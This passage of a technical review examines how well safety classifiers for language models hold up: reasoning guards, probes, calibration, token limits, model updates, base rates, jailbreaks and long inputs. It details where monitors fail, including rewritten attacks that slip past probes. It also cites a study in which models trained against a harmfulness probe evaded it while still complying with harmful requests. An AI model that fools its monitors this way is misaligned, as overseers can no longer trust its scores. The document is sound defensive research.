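Later studies mostly agree about the scores. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) compared the smallest GuardReasoner with a small classifier that gives only labels. At a 1% false positive rate, the reasoning guard caught 10.1% of unsafe items, while the label-only classifier caught 44.8%. A follow-up on guards that also read images, *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026), found that 99.8% of a reasoning guard's scores were at 0 or 1. A label-only guard trained on the same data had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 4.3%.

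Na built both label-only classifiers, and in each comparison the two guards started from different base models. The text guards in Na's study and the Apple study were also both trained on GuardReasoner's data, so the evidence is not fully independent. But the eight untuned models show the same loss without that training. The effect also appears outside safety. *Computational emotion analysis with multimodal LLMs* (2025) found that turning on reasoning pushed the probability of the chosen rating to nearly 1 in all three models examined.

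The evidence that reasoning improves accuracy is weaker. Na trained the same 1.2-billion-weight Llama model twice on the same conversations, once with the reasoning and once with only the labels. Average F1 was 81.35% with reasoning and 81.42% without. Chegini and colleagues, by contrast, trained their classifier on examples with reasoning and then had it answer without reasoning, which may have lowered the accuracy of those answers.

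Other comparisons also show little gain or a loss:

- In *GMP* (2026), a content moderation benchmark, reasoning lowered DeepSeek-v3.1's F1 from 0.57 to 0.47.
- *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (2026) reports a lower F1 with reasoning for every model tested, at a threshold of 0.5.
- Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *AdaGuard*, report an average F1 of 89.3% for their guard without reasoning and 89.7% with it. When the guard chose for itself which cases to reason about, it reached 90.3%.

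The amount of reasoning also matters. In tests by Kazemi Rad and colleagues, OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b had an average F1 of 90.5% at its low effort setting and 82.0% at its high setting, where it wrote eight times as much. If a guard reasons only about hard cases, some of its scores come from direct answers and others from reasoned ones, and a threshold chosen for one kind may not suit the other.

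Researchers disagree about how much reasoning affects the verdict. Na trained a probe on a reasoning guard's activations at the moment of the verdict and applied it to earlier points in the text. The average probability of harm was about 0.67 at both the start and the end, which suggests that the verdict was determined before the guard wrote anything. But an average over many inputs can stay flat while individual scores rise and fall, and untuned Llama-3-8B reversed most of its false alarms when it reasoned first. Reasoning probably changes fewer verdicts in a guard already trained on safety labels than in an untuned model.

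### Confidence stated in words

If the label token's probability no longer reflects any uncertainty, the operator could prompt the model to output a numerical confidence score instead. Chegini and colleagues tried this with QwQ-32B, using the same prompt for both the numerical score and the token probability. The table gives average recall at a 1% false positive rate.

| Source of the score | Direct answer | After reasoning |
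|---|---|---|
| Probability of the label token | 30.6% | 16.8% |
| Confidence stated from 0 to 100 | 10.0% | 15.5% |

Token scores were clearly better than stated confidence when the model answered directly. After reasoning, the two were nearly equal, and stated confidence did better on three of the nine datasets. The prompt also matters. With the prompt used for the main results, QwQ-32B's token score after reasoning gave a recall of only 8.1%.

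Stated confidence does badly at strict thresholds partly because models use few distinct numbers. If 30 of 1,000 safe items get "95", the operator can flag all 30 or none, and no threshold gives exactly ten false alarms. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) describes a similar gap in a system that rejects uncertain predictions. To reach 98% accuracy, the system had to jump from rejecting 23.6% of its predictions to 39.7%, with no setting in between. Using the probabilities of the digit tokens, rather than the digits the model wrote, gave at least 80 times as many distinct values.

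Finer-grained confidence scores may still measure something other than correctness. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, found that stated confidence was a better predictor of whether a general model would stand by its answer than of whether the answer was right. This also held for four reasoning models. Studies comparing stated confidence with token scores reach different conclusions, and *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) shows that which one performs better can depend on how researchers set up the comparison. For a classifier that blocks at a strict threshold, the Apple results favour the token score from a direct answer.

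### Combining or repeating runs

Chegini and colleagues also ran each model with and without reasoning and averaged the two scores. This worked well for detecting answers that a source document doesn't support. On one such dataset, QwQ-32B's recall at a 1% false positive rate was 26.6% without reasoning, 70.6% with reasoning and 79.2% with the averaged score.

The gains on safety were much smaller. For the five chat models, averaging gave a recall between 20.0% and 34.3%. It beat the direct score in three of them, by at most 1.3 percentage points, and did worse in the other two. Averaging recovers most of the recall that reasoning loses, but it needs two runs to reach about the same recall as the direct run alone.

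A simpler remedy is to tell the model to answer "unsafe" only if it is at least 90% certain. On ToxicChat, this raised QwQ-32B's recall from 21.5% to 40.1% when the model reasoned first. Answering without reasoning still worked better overall.

The model can also reason several times, and the share of runs that reach each verdict estimates the average in the formula above. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) tested this on general questions about images. Reasoning usually made token probabilities worse calibrated, but it improved the calibration of agreement between runs in all 16 combinations of model and dataset.

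Agreement between repeated runs may reveal much less about a trained guard. When Na had the reasoning guard for images and text write its reasoning again, only 2.5% of its verdicts on text changed. The guard's error rate is well above that, so it must repeat most of its mistakes from run to run. Ten runs would also allow only eleven possible scores, too few for a strict threshold.

### When there is no score at all

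To control cost, operators often limit how many tokens a model may produce, and reasoning counts toward that limit. If the limit is too low, the model can use all its tokens on hidden reasoning and return an empty reply. Software that requires a number may then fill in a default.

Leong (2026) found this fault by accident in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, a paper mainly about changes in traffic and abstention. Leong asked 31 general models to rate the risk of a prompt from 0 to 1, with a limit of 16 tokens. Twelve seemed to rate everything at about 1.0, even harmless questions. Leong first blamed their training, but several were reasoning models that had returned nothing. Leong's software had turned the empty replies into 1.0, whereas a default of 0 would have let every attack through.

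In a follow-up test, o3, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro each rated 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts. With a limit of 16 tokens, none of them returned any valid scores. With a limit of 500 tokens, they returned 100, 100 and 99 valid scores respectively, and those scores perfectly separated the harmful prompts from the harmless ones. *SLMJury* (2026) describes the same failure in small reasoning models with a limit of ten tokens.

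Limits between these extremes may be more dangerous, because harmful prompts needed more tokens. Leong fitted a curve to the share of valid replies from o3 at a limit of $T$ tokens:

$$P(\text{valid}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k(T - T_{50})}}$$

$T_{50}$ is the token limit at which half the replies are valid, and $k$ sets how steeply that share rises with the limit. $T_{50}$ was 46 and $k$ was 0.173 for harmless prompts, compared with 117 and 0.047 for harmful ones. At a limit of 60 tokens, these values give a valid score for about 92% of harmless prompts but only 6% of harmful ones. The harmful prompts had long strings of odd characters attached, so the prompts' length may account for some of the difference. Leong measured the curves only for o3.

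A higher token limit doesn't always prevent empty replies. With a limit of at least 200 tokens, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini still gave no valid score for any of ten harmful prompts. An operator who runs an open guard model can avoid empty replies by stopping the reasoning at the limit and forcing a label, as Chegini and colleagues did after every token. But that score comes from unfinished reasoning, and in their example the probability moved from 9% to 99% as the reasoning progressed.

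### What to log

The log should record the reasoning setting, effort level and token limit for every decision, because a change to any of them can require a new threshold. It should also keep both label logits rather than a rounded probability. Logit differences of 8 and 12 both round to a probability of 1.000 at three decimal places, which loses the order that a strict threshold depends on.

Where the software allows it, the operator can also record a direct score before the reasoning starts. *CALIBER* (2026), a training method for general models, treats confidence before and after reasoning as separate quantities and calibrates each one. With both scores, an operator can see how far reasoning moved the score and test whether the direct score would have given better recall.

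When a score is missing, the operator should log the number of tokens used, the reason the reply ended, and a separate value for "no valid score", never 0 or 1. Leong recommends treating an empty reply as a failure, which in practice means sending the item to another check. The operator should also count missing scores separately on a fixed set of known attacks, because the rate across all traffic can be low even when most attacks go unscored. Leong's curves imply that, at 60 tokens, about 8% of scores would be missing in mostly harmless traffic even though 94% of the attacks had gone unscored.

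## What happens when the monitored model changes and the classifier does not?

Updating a chatbot can change a safety classifier's scores even if the classifier stays the same. The update changes the activations that a probe reads. It may also change how often the chatbot refuses and how it writes, which affects a guard model that checks its answers.

A probe is fitted to one model, as Kramár and colleagues fitted theirs to Gemini 2.5 Flash. If the next version's activation vectors have a different length, the old probe can't run, and the operator will notice. If the length stays the same, the probe still returns a score between 0 and 1, whether or not that score is still meaningful.

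### A simulated update

The most alarming result on this question comes from *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026). The team took 10,000 comments, half of them toxic, from Civil Comments, a public collection of news-site comments that people have rated for toxicity. They used two Qwen models to turn each comment into an embedding, the activations at the last token scaled to a length of 1. They trained a logistic regression, the simplest kind of probe, on these embeddings and then froze it. To imitate updates to the monitored model, they perturbed the test embeddings by increasing amounts and scored them again.

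A disturbance of 0.01 lowered ROC-AUC by less than 5%. At 0.028, ROC-AUC fell from between 0.85 and 0.90 to 0.50, which is chance level, and it stayed there at larger disturbances. Accuracy fell to 51.7%, but average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73. According to the paper, 72% of the errors had a confidence above 0.8, so a system that passes on only uncertain items for review would not have passed on most of the errors.

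A linear probe can stay this confident because its confidence depends only on how far its sum is from zero. If an update adds a change $\varepsilon$ to the activations $\psi$, the sum becomes

$$W^{\top}(\psi + \varepsilon) + b = (W^{\top}\psi + b) + W^{\top}\varepsilon$$

Suppose the probe's sum for a toxic comment was 2.0 before the model changed, which gives an unsafe probability of 0.88. If the change adds −4.5, the new sum is −2.5, and the probe labels the comment "safe" with a confidence of 0.92. Large random changes flip the sign of many sums without pulling them toward zero, and only a sum near zero gives low confidence. The formula doesn't measure whether the activations still resemble those the probe was trained on.

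### Checking the geometry

Sahoo and colleagues describe a disturbance of 0.02 as a turn of about 1 degree, which would make probes extraordinarily fragile. For one of their three methods, Gaussian noise, that figure is wrong. The 0.02 is the standard deviation of the noise in each coordinate, and the smaller model's embeddings have 896 coordinates, so the length of the noise is

$$\lVert\varepsilon\rVert \approx 0.02 \times \sqrt{896} \approx 0.60$$

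In so many dimensions, random noise is almost perpendicular to the embedding. The embedding has a length of 1, so noise with a length of 0.60 turns it by about 31 degrees. At a noise level of 0.028, where the collapse was complete, the angle is about 40 degrees. The noise is also large relative to the individual coordinates, which have a typical size of 0.033. A probe's failure under this much noise is far less surprising than failure after a turn of 1 degree.

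The paper's own explanation doesn't account for the collapse either. It assumes a typical sum of 1 with noise of 0.60, which would flip about one decision in 20, far too few to reduce accuracy to chance. The calculation may leave out the rescaling of each coordinate before classification, which magnifies noise in coordinates that normally vary little.

The second method adds the same short vector to every embedding. At 0.02, this does turn the embeddings by about 1 degree. But the extra term $W^{\top}\varepsilon$ is then the same for every comment, so it shifts all the sums equally and keeps their order, apart from a tiny effect of scaling the embeddings back to length 1. ROC-AUC should barely change. Yet the paper reports that all three methods (the third is a rotation) lowered it to between 0.46 and 0.52 at the largest disturbance. It is hard to see how adding a fixed vector could produce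 that result, so the experiment may not have followed the formula.

The confidence figures don't agree with one another:

- With 51.7% accuracy, 48.3% of decisions are wrong, and 72% of those is 35% of all items. The paper gives 38.4%.
- ECE rises from 1.2% to 22.6% in the text, but from 6.1% to 26.9% in a figure.
- At chance-level accuracy, right and wrong decisions should have similar confidence. If 72% of both were above 0.8, average confidence would normally be about 0.87, well over the reported 0.73.

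The general warning about confident errors follows from the formula for the sum and doesn't depend on these numbers. The 72% figure isn't suitable for planning a real update.

Sahoo and colleagues also conclude that instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, makes toxic and harmless text harder to separate. They compared a base model with 0.6 billion weights to an instruction-tuned one with 4 billion, so the difference in separability could come from model size. They did not test a real model update, and they acknowledge that real updates may change embeddings in other ways.

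### Probes on real model versions

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) ran the test missing from the simulation by training linear probes on activations from Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, freezing them, and applying them to updated versions of the same models. The probes covered four tasks: detecting harmful prompts, detecting personal information, detecting high-stakes situations, and telling unsafe prompts from harmless lookalikes in XSTest. Six layers, up to twelve updates per model and five probes per setting gave 2,520 tests. The five probes in each setting shared most of their training data, so far fewer of the results are independent.

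| Update to the monitored model | Median change in ROC-AUC | Tests that lost at least 0.05 | Tests that ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit or 4-bit weights, standard rounding | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| GPTQ or AWQ (rounding guided by sample text) | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| 8-bit weights and activations | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA fine-tuning | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA, merged into the weights | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
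| QLoRA (LoRA on a 4-bit model) | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Quantizing the monitored model hardly affected how well the probes ranked prompts. Fine-tuning it often made the ranking worse, although the typical loss was moderate. About one in seven tests after fine-tuning ended with a probe that Duan considers unusable, but the probes did not generally fall to chance level.

The damage depended heavily on the task. ROC-AUC fell by at least 0.05 in 57% of the tests on personal information, 36% of those on harmful prompts and 8% of those on XSTest. Some of the fine-tuning taught the models to remove personal information from text, which may have changed the activations that the personal-information probe uses.

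Model updates reduced recall at a strict false positive limit more than they reduced ROC-AUC. For harmful prompts, the median loss across all updates, including quantization, which had little effect, was 0.024 in ROC-AUC and 10 percentage points in recall at a 1% false positive rate. The recall figure is noisy because the test sets had at most about 150 safe items, so a 1% limit allowed only one false alarm. It also applies only if the operator resets the threshold after each update to hold the 1% limit.

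The updated models still contained the information that the probes needed. In 42 of the settings, Duan trained new probes on the updated activations, and these recovered a median of 98% of the lost ROC-AUC. Duan also tried a repair that needs no safety labels. It runs the same prompts through the old and new models, fits a map from the new activations back to the old ones, and feeds the mapped activations to the old probe. This worked in all 111 cases that needed repair, but the standard was fairly lenient. The probe had to regain half its loss or reach a ROC-AUC of 0.70. Because ROC-AUC measures ranking, meeting this standard doesn't show whether the old threshold works again.

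A follow-up by Bakker and Louizos (2026), *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, found larger losses on XSTest. They fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models to refuse harmful requests, using only 256 or 512 examples, and ordinary probes lost between 4.8 and 9.8 points of ROC-AUC on a 100-point scale. Duan's XSTest probes, by contrast, had been the most stable of the four kinds. Both studies used LoRA and QLoRA on models of similar size, so the type of update alone doesn't predict the loss.

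Bakker and Louizos also tested a probe designed to survive updates. They record the original model's activations for a fixed set of example prompts, called anchors. For each new prompt, they calculate the angle between its activations $u$ and the activations $v$ of each anchor:

$$s(u, v) = \arccos\left(\frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\,\lVert v \rVert}\right)$$

The probe receives the angles between a prompt and each anchor instead of the activations, so a change to the model that preserves those angles does not affect the score. When these probes drew on activations from six layers together, they lost 0.1 to 1.2 points on the larger model and 3.3 to 4.2 on the smaller one.

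Replacing the monitored model with an unrelated one is a much bigger change. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B have the same number of layers and activations of the same length, so a probe trained on one will run on the other, but in the main tests it did no better than chance. Because the two companies trained their models separately, the same position in the list of activations means something different in each. Anchored probes can still work on the other model, though less well. When predicting whether Llama Guard 3 would flag a model's answers to BeaverTails prompts, they averaged a ROC-AUC of 94.9 on the model they were trained on and 86.4 on another. In a related test, moving to another model lowered ROC-AUC from 94.1 to 84.0, and recall at a 10% false positive rate fell further, from 82.2% to 60.5%.

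### A stable ranking with a broken threshold

The mildest results come from *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026). Tsatsos trained probes on four base models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families and applied them unchanged to two successors of each. One was the developer's instruction-tuned chat model, and the other was a reasoning model that DeepSeek distilled by training the base model on 800,000 examples prepared with a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1.

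Moving to a new model changed ROC-AUC by −0.011 to +0.027 on XSTest and by −0.015 to +0.053 on OR-Bench, a set of toxic prompts and harmless prompts that sound dangerous. These changes are small for such heavy retraining. Probes that predict whether a model will solve a task also carry over to later versions to some extent. In *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026), probes from early in a model's training had a ROC-AUC of 0.72 to 0.77 on later checkpoints.

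Tsatsos reports cosines of 0.79 to 0.96 between the distilled and base models' activations for the same prompt, which correspond to angles of 16 to 38 degrees. The noise that broke the probe in the simulation turned embeddings by a similar angle. The results probably differ because training moves the activations of similar prompts in similar ways, while the simulated noise moved each one at random. Tsatsos left out models that had only gone through reinforcement learning because they had barely changed, with cosines of at least 0.9998, or angles of about 1 degree or less.

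Tsatsos also measured the safety direction, which runs from the average activations of safe prompts to those of unsafe prompts, and found that it turned by 17 to 35 degrees. In a simple model where both groups form round clouds of equal size, a turn of angle $\theta$ leaves the old probe with a fraction $\cos\theta$ of the separation between them. At 30 degrees that fraction is 87%, which would lower a ROC-AUC of 0.90 only to about 0.87. On the distilled models, the probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation, more than the 82% to 86% expected from the angles.

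Tsatsos compared models of the same size and found that new probes trained on the instruction-tuned versions had a ROC-AUC 0.016 to 0.052 higher than probes on the base models. This also contradicts the claim that instruction tuning makes unsafe text harder to detect.

Distillation changed the probes' false positive rate at a fixed threshold more than it changed how well they ranked prompts. At a threshold of 0.5, the original probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless OR-Bench prompts on the base models and 38% to 68% on the distilled models, even though ROC-AUC on OR-Bench changed by no more than 0.042.

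The likely cause is that the sums all shifted by the same amount, which is the effect the fixed vector should have had in the simulation. If an update raises every sum by 1.0, a harmless prompt's score can rise from 0.67 to 0.85 and cross a threshold of 0.8, while ROC-AUC stays the same. Real updates probably combine a shift like this with some reordering, and only the reordering lowers ROC-AUC.

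A developer can also cause such a shift deliberately. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), researchers trained models to lower their scores on a fixed harmfulness probe. The models' activations soon crossed to the safe side of the probe's boundary, but the models kept complying with harmful requests. Ordinary updates don't optimise against the probe, but an operator who uses a probe's score in training can no longer trust that probe as a monitor.

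### Guard models and a new model's answers

Liu and colleagues tested how a guard model's calibration depends on the model whose answers it checks. They took answers to HarmBench jailbreak prompts, each answer labelled by people as harmful or harmless, and grouped them by the model that wrote them. The table gives ECE for six of the nine guards and five of the ten response models, with the number of answers in brackets.

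| Guard model | Llama 2 (69) | Qwen (62) | Koala (59) | Solar (45) | Zephyr (33) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 10.5% | 23.0% | 27.4% | 49.4% | 38.5% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 7.9% | 5.8% | 30.4% | 27.1% | 39.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 27.4% | 17.1% | 36.5% | 31.0% | 23.1% |
| Aegis (Defensive) | 40.8% | 27.1% | 31.3% | 22.2% | 30.9% |
| MD-Judge | 24.1% | 14.4% | 26.2% | 19.3% | 17.9% |
| WildGuard | 17.0% | 9.2% | 37.3% | 15.5% | 21.3% |

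If a company switched from Llama 2 to Solar and left Llama Guard unchanged, the classifier's expected calibration error (ECE) on such answers would rise from 10.5% to 49.4%. With the defensive version of Aegis, the same switch would lower ECE from 40.8% to 22.2%.

The groups are small enough to inflate ECE. With 15 bins, the 45 Solar answers average three per bin, and even a perfectly calibrated guard could easily have an ECE of 3% to 13%, depending on how its scores are spread. The jump for Llama Guard is too large to be sampling error, but many of the smaller differences in the table could be.

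Liu and colleagues suggest that some guards were trained on too narrow a set of answers. The Llama Guard models were trained on answers from Meta's own models and Aegis on answers from Mistral, while WildGuard's training answers came from a wider range. Narrow training data may be part of the reason, but WildGuard's expected calibration error (ECE) still varies from 9.2% to 37.3%.

The share of harmful answers probably matters as much. Llama Guard tends to label harmful content "safe", which can't cause a mistake on a refusal because refusals are harmless. Llama 2 was known for refusing often, so most of its answers were probably harmless and this tendency would have caused few errors. Aegis (Defensive) leans toward "unsafe", which hurts it most on harmless answers, and it did worst on Llama 2. Eight of the nine guards also had their lowest F1 on Llama 2, as one would expect where harmful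 answers are rare. If this explanation is right, a guard's calibration can change after a model update even if the guard treats each kind of answer as before.

### Style alone

To separate style from content, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, had a language model rewrite 100 existing answers, half of them harmful, as lists, news reports or stories. People labelled the rewritten answers again without seeing the old labels, and the two sets of labels agreed at least 99% of the time. Lists had little effect on the four classifiers tested. Stories had the most:

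| Classifier | Harmful answers missed, original → story | Harmless answers flagged, original → story |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier (Llama 2) | 12% → 36% | 22% → 14% |
| ShieldGemma (9B) | 50% → 70% | 10% → 4% |
| WildGuard | 2% → 12% | 12% → 6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% → 2% | 12% → 18% |

Each answer counts for two percentage points, so the change for Llama Guard 3 amounts to one harmful answer and three harmless ones. The HarmBench classifier missed 12 more harmful answers out of 50, which is a clear effect. *Style Over Substance* (2026) reports that adding a single sentence to an answer changed 8% to 20% of verdicts on some safety classifiers, even though the content stayed the same. One guard model already in use changed 12% of its verdicts when the sentence presented the answer as course material, but another was unaffected.

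These rates are probably higher than an operator would see, because an ordinary update is unlikely to turn every answer into a story. The first three classifiers in the table flagged fewer answers, both harmful and harmless, while Llama Guard 3 flagged more of both. This would happen if the new style shifted all of a classifier's scores in the same direction. If an update made a chatbot's answers more like stories, a classifier like the first three would let more harmful answers through but raise fewer false alarms.

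## What happens when the classifier meets different inputs?

A classifier's scores can lose their meaning even if neither the classifier nor the monitored model changes, because live traffic can differ from the test set in three ways. Users may send new kinds of input, such as another language, longer documents or jailbreaks that did not exist at the time of the test. The base rate of unsafe messages may rise or fall while the kinds of message stay the same. Or the operator may adopt a new policy, which changes the correct label for some messages even though their text is the same.

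### A different base rate

Suppose an operator tests a classifier on 20,000 messages, half of them unsafe. About 1,000 messages score close to 0.9, and 900 of those are unsafe, so the score is well calibrated. This means 9% of the unsafe messages and 1% of the safe ones receive this score.

Now suppose that only 1% of live messages are unsafe, but that the safe and unsafe messages otherwise resemble those in the test set. Out of 100,000 messages, 1,000 are unsafe and 99,000 are safe. About 90 of the unsafe messages (9%) and 990 of the safe ones (1%) score close to 0.9, so about 8.3% of the 1,080 messages with that score are unsafe. If only 0.1% of live messages are unsafe, about 9 unsafe and 999 safe messages score close to 0.9, and the unsafe share falls to 0.9%.

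The general rule is Bayes' theorem, written in odds:

$$\frac{q}{1-q} = \frac{s}{1-s} \times \frac{\pi_{\text{live}}/(1-\pi_{\text{live}})}{\pi_{\text{test}}/(1-\pi_{\text{test}})}$$

Here $s$ is a score calibrated on the test set, $q$ is the true probability that a live message with that score is unsafe, and each $\pi$ is a base rate. The table applies the rule to a test set that is half unsafe.

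| Score | Unsafe share in the test set | At a 1% base rate | At a 0.1% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 8.3% | 0.9% |
| 0.99 | 99% | 50% | 9% |
| 0.999 | 99.9% | 91% | 50% |

The classifier behaves as before, but it receives far more safe messages that it could wrongly flag. A system that blocks at a fixed threshold keeps the same false positive rate, but a reviewer who reads a score of 0.9 as "almost certainly unsafe" will be wrong more than nine times in ten.

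Expected calibration error (ECE) can miss the miscalibration that a change in base rate causes. Suppose a classifier gives a score of 0.9 to 90% of unsafe messages and 10% of safe ones, and 0.1 to all the others. Its confidence in the predicted label is always 0.9, and that label is correct for 90% of both safe and unsafe messages. The usual ECE, which compares confidence in the predicted label with accuracy, is therefore zero at any base rate. Yet when 1% of all messages are unsafe, only 8.3% of those scored 0.9 are unsafe.

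Public test sets have a much higher share of unsafe examples than ordinary traffic. In the sets Liu and colleagues used, that share ranged from 13% in ToxicChat to 100% in two sets of harmful prompts. An operator could convert the scores with the formula above, but would first have to estimate the base rate in live traffic by labelling a large sample of mostly harmless messages.

### New kinds of input

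The formula also assumes that safe and unsafe messages each look the way they did in the test. When they don't, no single correction follows from theory, and researchers have to check empirically whether the scores are still meaningful.

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) showed in a large study that calibration worsens as inputs shift away from the training data. They trained image, text and advertising models, then tested them on increasingly altered data. The image tests used 16 kinds of distortion at five strengths. A standard classifier of small photographs had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 5.7% or less on the best quarter of the distorted sets, a median of 12.7%, and 28.8% or more on the worst quarter. Its accuracy also fell, without a matching fall in confidence.

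Good calibration on ordinary test data usually did not carry over to different inputs. Temperature scaling, fitted on undistorted images, lowered the median ECE to 4.9%, but ECE was still at least 18.0% on the worst quarter. On the advertising data, it raised the median from 9.7% to 11.3%. These networks were small by present standards and none was a safety classifier, but guard models lose calibration in the same way.

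### Jailbreak prompts

Liu and colleagues tested six guards on HarmBench prompts that attack tools had turned into jailbreaks, and on various chatbots' responses to those prompts. The table compares these results with the same guards' ECE on HarmBench's plain harmful requests. The comparison is rough because the two sets of prompts come from different parts of HarmBench.

| Guard model | Plain harmful requests | Jailbreak prompts | Answers to jailbreak prompts |
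|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 68.1% | 69.3% | 30.8% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 30.3% | 59.6% | 24.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 8.8% | 46.2% | 20.8% |
| Aegis (Defensive) | 50.5% | 40.4% | 21.5% |
| Aegis (Permissive) | 59.4% | 54.4% | 12.1% |
| WildGuard | 6.3% | 34.9% | 13.1% |

The two guards with the best scores on plain requests, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, did much worse on jailbreak prompts. All six guards did better on the answers than on the jailbreak prompts. Liu and colleagues suspect that the prompts differ more from a guard's training data than the answers do. This is plausible, since a jailbreak hides what the user wants and a harmful answer usually doesn't.

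On jailbreak prompts, WildGuard had an ECE of 34.9% but also the highest F1 of any guard, 92.8%. This is possible because F1 depends only on which side of 0.5 a score falls, while ECE depends on how far from 0.5 it is. Suppose a guard classifies 1,000 jailbreak prompts, all unsafe. It flags 866 of them with a confidence of 0.75 and passes the other 134 with a confidence of 0.98. Precision is 100% and recall is 86.6%, which gives an F1 of 92.8%. But the guard is underconfident by 25 points on the prompts it flags and overconfident by 98 points on the ones it misses, so its ECE is 0.866 × 0.25 + 0.134 × 0.98, or about 35%. A system that blocks at 0.5 would stop 87% of these attacks, while one that blocks at 0.9 would stop none.

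Those scores are invented, but any scores that fit both figures must include a lot of underconfidence. An F1 of 92.8% means that at most 13.4% of decisions were wrong, and overconfidence can't add more to ECE than the error rate. At least 21 points of the ECE must come from decisions that were right more often than their confidence implied. That is surprising because the guard was overconfident on ordinary prompts, and the two figures may not have been calculated from exactly the same decisions. Either way, the high F1 is not evidence that a strict threshold would work on jailbreaks.

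### Long inputs

Kramár and colleagues ran the clearest test of a fixed threshold when inputs change. They trained most of their Gemini probes only on short inputs and chose every threshold on short prompts. They then applied the probes and thresholds unchanged to inputs of up to about a million tokens, with a harmful request placed before, after or between large amounts of ordinary code. The last column of the table below covers short attacks that Gemini had rewritten to make them harder to detect.

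| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long inputs flagged | Rewritten attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 47.6% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% | 43.4% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long inputs | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 35.5% |
| Rolling-window attention probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 42.5% |
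| Probe designed by AlphaEvolve | 9.7% | 4.8% | 1.7% | 27.6% |
| MultiMax probe with 20 heads | 9.5% | 0.0% | 82.1% | 38.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to classify | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% | 20.7% |

The linear probe fails because it averages over all tokens. Suppose each token of a harmful request contributes +5 and each harmless token −3. With 100 tokens of each, the average is +1 and the score is 0.73. If the same 100 harmful tokens sit among 900,000 harmless ones, the average is −2.999 and the score is 0.05, which means 95% confidence that the input is safe. An attention probe learns which tokens to weight more heavily, but 900,000 harmless tokens still outweigh the request.

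The rolling-window probe instead computes a weighted average over every run of ten neighbouring tokens and keeps the highest, so harmless text elsewhere can't dilute the score of a harmful passage. But keeping the maximum makes false alarms more likely on longer inputs. If one window in a million scores as harmful by chance, a harmless prompt with 1,000 windows triggers a false alarm 0.1% of the time, and one with 900,000 windows about 59% of the time. The MultiMax probe, which keeps the single highest-scoring token for each of its 20 heads, had this problem. It caught every long attack but flagged 82% of the harmless long inputs, against 1.1% of ordinary short ones.

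Training on long inputs worked best for long attacks but made training 22 times as expensive. The rolling-window design did nearly as well when trained only on short inputs, as did a probe found by AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve it. Neither remedy helped much against rewritten attacks. The rolling-window probe missed 42.5% of them, about the same as the attention probe it was meant to replace. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which Kramár and colleagues also use as a second stage for uncertain cases, did better but still missed one in five.

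### Prompts no one has published

Guards often do well on public benchmarks because developers train them on those benchmarks or on similar data. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, compared ten guards on 1,300 public prompts and 145 newly written ones. Qwen3Guard had the highest accuracy on the public prompts, 91.0%, but only 33.8% on the new ones. Granite Guardian 3.2's accuracy fell by only 6.5 percentage points.

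Part of Qwen3Guard's drop in accuracy comes from the mix of labels. Almost half of the public prompts are harmless, compared with ten of the new ones, so a guard that tends to label prompts safe has an advantage on the public set. Still, the published figures imply that Qwen3Guard caught at least 83% of the harmful public prompts and at most 36% of the harmful new ones, a drop of 47 points or more. The new prompts may be harder as well as unfamiliar. Young measured accuracy, not confidence, so the results don't show whether the guard's confidence was lower on the attacks it missed.

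Probes have the same problem. *False Sense of Security* (2025) reports that probes with over 98% accuracy on familiar data lost 15 to 99 percentage points on unfamiliar data, and attributes the losses to superficial patterns in the training examples. A probe that had lost the signal completely would still be right about half the time on a binary task with balanced labels. The largest drop leaves accuracy near zero, which probably means that a dataset had mostly one label and the probe gave nearly every item the other one.

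Leaving whole datasets out of training one at a time gives a fairer estimate, because every test set is then new to the probe. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, did this with 13 public datasets. They cite earlier work in which ROC-AUC was 8 to 16 points lower (on a 100-point scale) under this method than in ordinary testing. They appended a short instruction to the user's message, asking the monitored model to classify it, and had the probe read the activations at the end. This raised average ROC-AUC by up to about 4 points. They stress that the instruction improves ranking but does not recalibrate the scores, so an operator who adds it needs a new threshold.

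### Other languages

*Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (Du, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test of whether confidence falls along with accuracy. The study covered 25 decision models, which are language models fine-tuned to give a probability for each of several listed options. The tasks ranged from mathematics to customer requests and included two on safety (harmful requests and toxicity). Each model answered the same questions in English and in up to 13 other languages.

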